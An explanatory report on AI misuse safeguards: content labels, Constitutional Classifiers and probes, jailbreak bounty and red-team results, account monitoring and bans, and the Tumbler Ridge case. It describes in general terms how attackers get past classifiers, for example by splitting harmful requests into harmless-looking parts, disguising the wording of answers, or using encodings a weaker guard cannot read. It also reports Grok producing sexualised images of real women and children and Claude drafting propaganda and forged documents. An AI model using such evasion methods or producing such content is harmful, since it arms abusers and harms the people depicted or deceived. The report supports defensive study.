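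Fraudulent phone calls depend on deception, but a label is unlikely to reach the victim. An ordinary call has no post to label, the caller can choose voice software that adds no label, and the victim may send money before anyone checks the recording.

No field study in this literature measures whether AI labels reduce any of these harms. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* registers a randomised trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform, but its outcomes are whether users accept the information and how they interact with it. The closest evidence from a Western platform is a study of Twitter's warning labels on misleading posts. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, that study found no overall effect on how much people interacted with the posts, although warnings that explained the problem well could reduce interaction.

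Researchers outside the companies can do little to fill this gap. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that these researchers can post, reply or buy advertisements on a closed platform, but have limited control over how it distributes content. A platform could run the trial itself by hiding AI labels from a random group of users, then asking both groups about events that circulating fakes had misrepresented. This would measure false beliefs in real use, but not whether the labels had changed an election or protected anyone's reputation.

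## How do classifiers decide what to block, and how much gets past them?

Labels deal with content that is already in circulation, but an abuse classifier can stop a model from producing it. This matters most for content that is just as dangerous when people know its origin, such as instructions for a chemical weapon.

### From a written policy to a decision

A classifier begins as a written policy on what users may and may not get from the model. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a system for guarding its Claude models. The hard part is separating things that look alike. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

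The developer then needs examples of both kinds. Real requests for help with weapons are rare, so Anthropic had Claude write large numbers of prompts and answers for every category in the policy. The company translated some and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless questions from a contractor to teach the classifiers not to block such questions. A company using this method can respond quickly to a new kind of attack by changing the policy and generating new examples. However, invented requests may not resemble what users send, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists more realistic training data as a possible improvement.

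Next, the developer trains a language model, usually a small one, to give high scores to prohibited content and low scores to everything else. For most of its comparisons, Anthropic set the score that triggers a block so that each classifier would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. If every classifier blocks the same share of ordinary conversations, the best one is the one that stops the most attacks.

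The last choice is where to put the classifier. A classifier that checks the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. One that checks the answer scores the text the user would receive. Because chatbots show their text as they write it, this classifier has to keep scoring the unfinished answer and cut it off if the score gets too high. By then the user may have read part of it.

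Most large developers use both. OpenAI tested the two checks on GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in 2026, and reported these true positive rates:

| Topic | Check on the prompt | Check on the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the two checks failed independently, together they would catch 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. But if "overall" means that at least one check flagged the case, the prompt check added less than one percentage point in cybersecurity to what the answer check caught alone. The two probably miss many of the same cases, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same code. OpenAI picked difficult examples, including borderline ones from real traffic, so these figures don't show what share of all abuse the system catches.

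Some apparent misses are disagreements about the policy. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's safeguards with requests it had itself sorted into harmful and harmless. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. Some of the gap between this and the 94.8% in the table may come from requests that SecureBio would refuse but OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio also noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk.

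GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 82.9% of the same category, so the share that got through fell by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that biologists would notice.

### Dedicated classifiers and open guard models

Anthropic trained its classifiers for one subject, weapons of mass destruction, and they protect only its own models. A developer without the money to train its own classifiers can download an open guard model, a general-purpose classifier with public weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

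The two approaches overlap. OpenAI's monitor for biology and cybersecurity uses what the company calls a safety reasoner, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Because a model that reasons about each case is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI puts a fast classifier in front of it that checks only whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. Most conversations are about neither, so they never reach the reasoner. A dedicated system adds extra training on one subject and a lot of testing by people who try to break it.

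The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute points out that when a guard is less capable than the model it protects, an attacker may be able to prompt the model in a language or code that the guard can't interpret. A developer who upgrades the chatbot but keeps the old guard can therefore make the system easier to attack. This is a particular concern for small open guard models, which many developers will install once and leave unchanged.

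Dedicated classifiers may work well on their own subject and do nothing on others. The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts needed much more time to get past the same model's safeguards for biological misuse than for other malicious requests. Some of this difference may come from the subjects themselves, because a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying people. But a company that advertises strong classifiers may have them for only one or two subjects, and their results are weak evidence of how it handles fraud or harassment.

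### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic announced its first version in February 2025. People often quote its results together, although they come from different versions of the system.

The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside testers for two months. Testers got ten prohibited questions and could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that produced detailed answers to all ten. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power for everyday use. A system that blocks nearly everything is hard to break, so this result alone couldn't show that the method was practical.

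Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it automatically with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training had let through. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, which was not statistically significant.

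Unlike automated prompts, people can adapt to what a classifier blocks. In the same month, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The company paid out $55,000.

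Anthropic counts 339 participants who passed at least one question, and they worked for about 3,700 hours in total. These numbers are too small to show that the public version was weaker than the prototype, which had withstood 3,000 hours of testing. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

The challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them after noticing an attack.

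### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the first design by splitting a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or by having the model disguise the wording of its answer. Both methods worked because one classifier checked only the prompt and another checked only the answer, so neither could assess the two together.

These attacks made the model's answers less accurate. In Anthropic's test on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get much worse advice than the model could otherwise give. Anthropic doesn't treat this as protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

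The new version, which Anthropic described in early 2026, changed three things.

First, a single "exchange" classifier read each answer together with its prompt, which made it easier to recognise an odd phrase in the answer as a code word set up in the prompt. This took 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

Second, Anthropic split the work between a small classifier that screens all traffic and a larger one that decides whether to block suspicious cases. In the first version of this design, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

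Third, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text. For each token, a language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each of them by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

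Here *a* is the list of activations at that token, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

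A probe's score would fluctuate too much if it depended on each token alone, so Anthropic averages it over neighbouring tokens. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. If an answer turned harmful halfway through, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning as well. Anthropic therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score for harm was highest.

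The probe alone did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It is more valuable alongside a text classifier, because the two make different mistakes. When Anthropic ran about 7,000 recorded attack attempts through its classifiers, the probe's ranking of the attempts by severity matched the text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. The final system uses this combination for suspicious cases, with slightly more weight on the probe.

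The recorded attempts came from people attacking other versions of the system, so they had no chance to adapt to a probe. Evidence about attackers who do adapt has to come from the tests with people.

### What counted as a success

Testers in these later rounds got eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a list of points based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer that a tester got from the guarded model counted if it scored at least half as well on that list as the unguarded model did. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five answers that counted, and a universal jailbreak if it produced all eight.

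A method that gets perfect answers to five of the questions is therefore not a high-risk vulnerability under this definition, even though someone who wants to make one particular weapon might need only one of those answers. The definition can also exaggerate the danger, because half of the points in a good answer may be useless without the other half.

The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested this way. Computing cost is relative to the old design.

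| System | Computing cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% in extra computing, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. Safeguards that need so little computing can run on every conversation, and a company has much less reason to switch them off when computing power is short.

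The test results suggest that the final system is more robust than the old one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and 13 in the old one, but they made far fewer attempts on the final system. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be found in the final system. The testers, questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

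The final round took an estimated 1,736 hours, less than half the time serious participants spent on the 2025 public challenge, and produced no universal jailbreak. Testers in the paid programme also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The old design's results also got worse with more testing. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of testing, but in later rounds testers found four methods that got Anthropic's newer build of the same design to answer all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours to find each one.

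How much refusals fell depends on the comparison. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but 0.38 was an uncertain increase measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's build of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop closer to a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These figures come from different periods and models, so small differences between them mean little.

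Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all traffic refused, including requests the system was right to block. The false positive rate should therefore be no more than about one in 2,000. Because requests for help with weapons are rare, most of the people refused are probably still innocent.

All of these tests cover only a few kinds of weapon. Outsiders carried out the attacks, but Anthropic wrote the questions, built the grader and decided what counted. The tests also measure the classifier only when it is running. During development, Anthropic found that ordinary software bugs could work as jailbreaks by letting some conversations bypass the classifier.

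### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute provides a more independent measure by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. For the second, they had to invent a method and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

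The increase is progress, but it comes from two well-defended systems and the most heavily defended subject. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and each jailbreak produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The institute concludes that safeguards improve mainly because companies work on them.

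In the institute's 2026 cybersecurity tests, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. The experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the attacks did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. An outsider would probably need more time to find them, because the institute's staff could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they learned immediately how the classifiers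 had scored each attempt.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 is close to the more than seven hours that the better-defended system in the 2025 report withstood on biological misuse, so strong protection may have spread to a second subject. These results don't show the time continuing to rise from hours to days. Attackers are also improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

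A jailbreak can also lead to government restrictions. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

### Why the same attack fails on one model and works on another

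The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. Experts chose the combinations for another 500. The tests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

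| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-made jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert-made jailbreaks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts hadn't tailored their attacks to any one model, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain the difference. Timm and colleagues say that developers of the weaker models could close the gap by using defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed, such as separate checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and the answer.

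Even within one company, protection can improve for one subject and not for others. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score in FAR.AI's test, but the UK institute broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and excluded any method that adapts to the model's responses, while the institute's experts adapted their attacks and had privileged information to help them. The perfect score therefore means that known tricks no longer work on that model without further effort, which should stop many casual abusers. It is little evidence that the model would withstand a skilled person with a few hours to spend.

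Random sampling could also have missed some working attacks. Even with no successes in 1,000 samples, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% rate would mean hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks. Someone looking for them would have to make many failed attempts first, and each attempt that sets off a classifier gives the provider a reason to look at the account.

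## What do providers catch when they monitor accounts, and what do they do about it?

A classifier that blocks an answer checks only one exchange, and the user can return later with a different request, so providers also monitor accounts over time. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The account's other requests described a wider covert effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned about this effort by reading the account's requests together, and it banned the account.

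Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual process. Detection tools flag worrying activity, and investigators read it to find out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares some of them with governments and other companies. In milder cases it may only warn the user. Some investigations start with an outside tip. OpenAI's investigators also use AI agents to search for suspicious patterns.

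Investigators group related accounts because many requests in an abusive operation are harmless by themselves. One network in OpenAI's report posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and a reviewer might have found little wrong with any one translation. Together, the accounts had also produced fake bar association cards and demands for advance fees, in the names of at least six invented law firms.

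The user already has the answers by the time anybody reviews them, so monitoring suits abuse that takes many requests over several weeks, such as fraud or propaganda. It is a poor defence against someone who needs only one set of instructions for a weapon, so providers apply their strictest blocking to requests for such instructions.

### Bans, appeals and published cases

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the fullest public figures on bans. Anthropic had reported far fewer for the second half of 2025. The appeal figures for that period come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

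| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in six months. That could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a few mass removals of fake accounts, and the totals don't separate these. Many of the bans may be unrelated to harmful requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, and the totals count such a ban the same as one for hacking.

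Detailed cases are much rarer. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were "just a subset" of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because investigators knew enough about the attackers' techniques, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable totals, though OpenAI describes individual operations. Its February report covers two frauds, a probable Chinese attempt to approach US officials and analysts through a fake consulting firm, and four covert influence campaigns. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more groups of accounts, one of which posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.

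In February Google (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware, and that it had disabled the accounts associated with this activity. In May it announced the first case it had found of an attacker using what it believed was an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's work for hacked organisations as well as on activity in Gemini, so not all of its cases came from account monitoring.

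### A hacker on other people's accounts

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts 42 targets, at least 14 of which the attacker broke into. The attacker copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors, and took a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Using this and older stolen data, the attacker built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

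Anthropic disrupted the campaign only after much of the damage had occurred, and it doesn't explain how it noticed the attacker. The attacker would have been hard to spot because the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's own software use Claude. The malicious requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Banning the account behind a stolen key would also cut off the key's real owner, while the attacker could switch to another key.

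Attacks can also move faster than human review. Anthropic describes a break-in at a software company by suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from first access to mass data theft in hours. A ban the next morning could protect later victims but would come too late to prevent that theft.

### A propaganda operation on daily radio

The same report describes a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts for a local radio station. The user also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and produced forged government documents. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources and carried on.

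Anthropic found this operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. By then the material was on FM radio every day, and local news outlets were carrying it. Anthropic rated it Category Four on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread, from Category One (a single community on a single platform) to Category Six. OpenAI's investigation of another pro-Russian campaign in Africa also began with an outside lead, from Meta, and that campaign had reached the low end of Category Four.

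Anthropic stopped another operation at Category Two. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The sites looked independent, but investigators used their shared hosting to trace them to one account. Most of the articles drew little observable response. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience. That may be true, but many influence operations never build one.

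An example from OpenAI suggests why. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts for X with one prompt, and six different accounts published one each. The most successful post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. If reach depends mainly on who posts, banning an operation from the writing tool may do little to it if it already has an audience.

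The most successful operations that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 used people and institutions with some credibility. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a supposed Latin American research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Its forged recordings led to official denials, and OpenAI rated it 5. An Iranian campaign, rated 4, placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the first article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. The campaign therefore published for about 15 months, although it may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

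### Why these figures give no catch rate

A provider's catch rate is the share of abusive operations that it catches. Nobody outside the companies knows how many operations they miss, and the companies can't fully know either. A provider that catches 90 of 100 operations could therefore publish the same report as one that catches 90 of 2,000.

Even finding no abuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The classifiers on those models may have kept attackers away. Attackers may also have found less protected models good enough, or some may have escaped notice.

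Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had found. OpenAI also seems to favour notable cases. Johnson writes that few of the influence campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2 on the six-point scale, but six that it publicised in 2026 rated between 3 and 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes one of the smaller ones, a Russian-linked fake institute rated at the low end of 3.

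Outside tips could provide a rough estimate of a provider's catch rate. If journalists and other companies reported 50 operations to a provider, and its own systems had already flagged 20 of them, the rate for operations of that kind would be about 40%. The estimate would be biased if outsiders mostly notice operations that have already become large, but it would be better than a count of bans. No provider appears to publish such an estimate.

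Companies have little reason to volunteer cases that they noticed and handled badly. The best-known example became public only after eight people had died.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that its abuse detection had identified for "furtherance of violent activities". CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that both automated tools and human investigators were involved. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Seek Your Sounds quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

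On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The provincial government says OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials on the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account. A day later, the representatives asked the province for a police contact.

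The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name. She had somehow got past the company's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts.

On 26 February OpenAI said it had changed its policy on referring accounts to police. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

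OpenAI's detection worked in this case. It flagged the right person eight months before the attack, and people at the company understood the conversations well enough to debate calling the police. OpenAI enforced its rules by banning the account, but the ban did not warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision.

Nobody can know whether a report to police would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had to consider the conversations serious enough to act on, and the effect of their action would have had to last eight months. OpenAI's assurance about its new policy also concerns only one case, whose outcome is already known. Judging the new threshold would require knowing how many other accounts OpenAI reports to police under it and how many of their owners are dangerous.

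### Wrong bans and private conversations

A wrong ban can cut off someone who relies on the account for work. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the number it imposed. That is roughly a lower bound on its wrong bans, since many people never appeal. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

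The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two half-years. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. No AI Lockout argues that every appeal should get a real review and a real reason, and that users shouldn't need public pressure to get a company's attention. A provider could object that precise reasons teach abusers what to avoid. It could reasonably keep its detection methods secret on those grounds, but they are a weak reason for not telling users which rule the company thinks they broke.

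Monitoring also requires access to conversations that users may consider private. According to OpenAI's February report, its investigators saw a Cambodian fraud network's accounts and staff reports, its estimates of how much money it could take from each victim, and a request for tax advice from a user who gave "scammer" as an occupation. The company has the same technical access to chats about an illness or a divorce.

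Having software do the first check reduces the intrusion, but less than it might seem to. Investigators often need to read an account's harmless requests to understand its suspicious ones, and a mistaken flag can expose an innocent person's whole history to a stranger.

### Should providers have to tell the police?

The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026 and that survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The survivors contend that the company should have notified the police when it closed the account. Their case is strong in one respect, because OpenAI's staff had taken the conversations seriously enough to ban the user and consider a referral. A ban without a report also makes it harder for the company to see what the person does next and leaves the people who could intervene uninformed.

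OpenAI says it sets a high threshold for referring users to police because too many referrals also do harm, for instance when officers arrive at the home of a distressed user who poses no danger. This concern is serious because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider flags 5,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and one owner in 1,000 will go on to attack someone. If the provider reported them all, police would receive the names of five future attackers and 4,995 other people, including novelists, angry teenagers and people in a mental health crisis.

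Supporters of reporting can reply that reviewers could refer only the few cases that worry them most to the police, and that an unnecessary visit is a small harm compared with eight deaths. But choosing those few cases is what went wrong in June 2025. A lower threshold would have caught this attacker, while also leading to more police visits to harmless people, some of which could end badly.

Reporting users to the police could also change what people tell a chatbot. Someone with violent thoughts who expects to be reported may keep quiet or use a model that nobody monitors, and the provider would then lose the chance to notice. But many users will not read a referral policy, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

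OpenAI was already allowed to report threats, but a legal duty would require it to do so. Lawmakers would then set the threshold for reporting, instead of a company that has to weigh public safety against its customers' trust. But if companies faced penalties for missed reports and none for needless ones, they would report too much, and police would have to search for the serious cases among the rest. Lawmakers could limit the duty to threats that a human reviewer has judged credible, although this would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

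Existing duties to report child abuse images are only a partial model for reporting violent conversations, because the image is itself evidence of a crime, while a reviewer who reads a conversation has to predict what the user will do. Courts may act before lawmakers do. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, providers will have a strong financial reason to report more users, even if no statute requires it.

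## Why do safeguards fail to stop sexual images of real people and children?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children and gets them taken down, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Safeguards ought to stop these images better than any other abuse, because making or keeping one is already a crime in many countries. People use the same technology to make sexual fakes of adults, mostly women. Safeguards fail partly because of limits in what the tools can recognise, and partly because some services hardly use them.

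### What each tool can catch

Developers try to remove abuse images from training data, but some still get in. In 2025 the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 12,000 reports from companies that had found such images in training data, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Removing them is worthwhile but doesn't make a model safe, because a model that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

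Some innocent-sounding prompts get past prompt filters and produce prohibited images, so safeguards rely heavily on the classifier that checks the finished image. It has to judge whether the image is sexual and whether it shows a child, and age is hard to judge when an adult looks young. For adults, the legality of a sexual edit may depend on whether the person consented, which the classifier can't tell from the image. A provider can either refuse all sexual edits of real people or rely on the user's claim of consent.

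Hash matching avoids these judgements because an analyst has already decided that a file is illegal and a program has added the file's fingerprint to a list. Companies can then check uploads against the list without holding the illegal images.

An ordinary hash, like the one in Content Credentials, changes completely when a single pixel changes. To recognise resized or recompressed copies, companies use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar fingerprints. The program reports a match if

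*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≤ *t*

Here *h*(*x*) is the fingerprint of the uploaded file, *h*(*y*) is a fingerprint on the list, *d* is the number of bits that differ between them, and *t* is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Suppose fingerprints have 256 bits and *t* is 30. If the bits were independent, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of them, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be extremely rare. A recompressed copy of a picture might differ from the original in only a few bits.

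Fingerprint matching misses a newly generated image because the image isn't a copy of anything on the list. Its fingerprint is about as far from the listed ones as any unrelated picture's. If somebody uses AI to alter a listed image, the result may still match, depending on how much has changed.

The IWF adds realistic AI images to its hash list, as its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains, and this helps stop them from circulating again. But analysts can list a file only after they find it, and by then the same user may have made hundreds more. Hash matching helps most when the victim already has the file. Young people in Britain can report an image of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. The IWF can sometimes get the image blocked before anyone posts it, but that block won't stop a new fake that a classmate makes from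 the same school photograph.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025, the social network X launched a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok's account on X to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

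The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok has made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error would change the estimate by only about 1% either way. There is more uncertainty about which images count as sexualised and how many showed a real person who hadn't agreed.

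The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, or about 2,100 a day. That estimate rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth through chance. In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed about 35 illegal AI-generated images a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many sexualised pictures don't meet the legal definition of abuse material, but they suggest how easily one popular product could produce images faster than people can add them to a list by hand.

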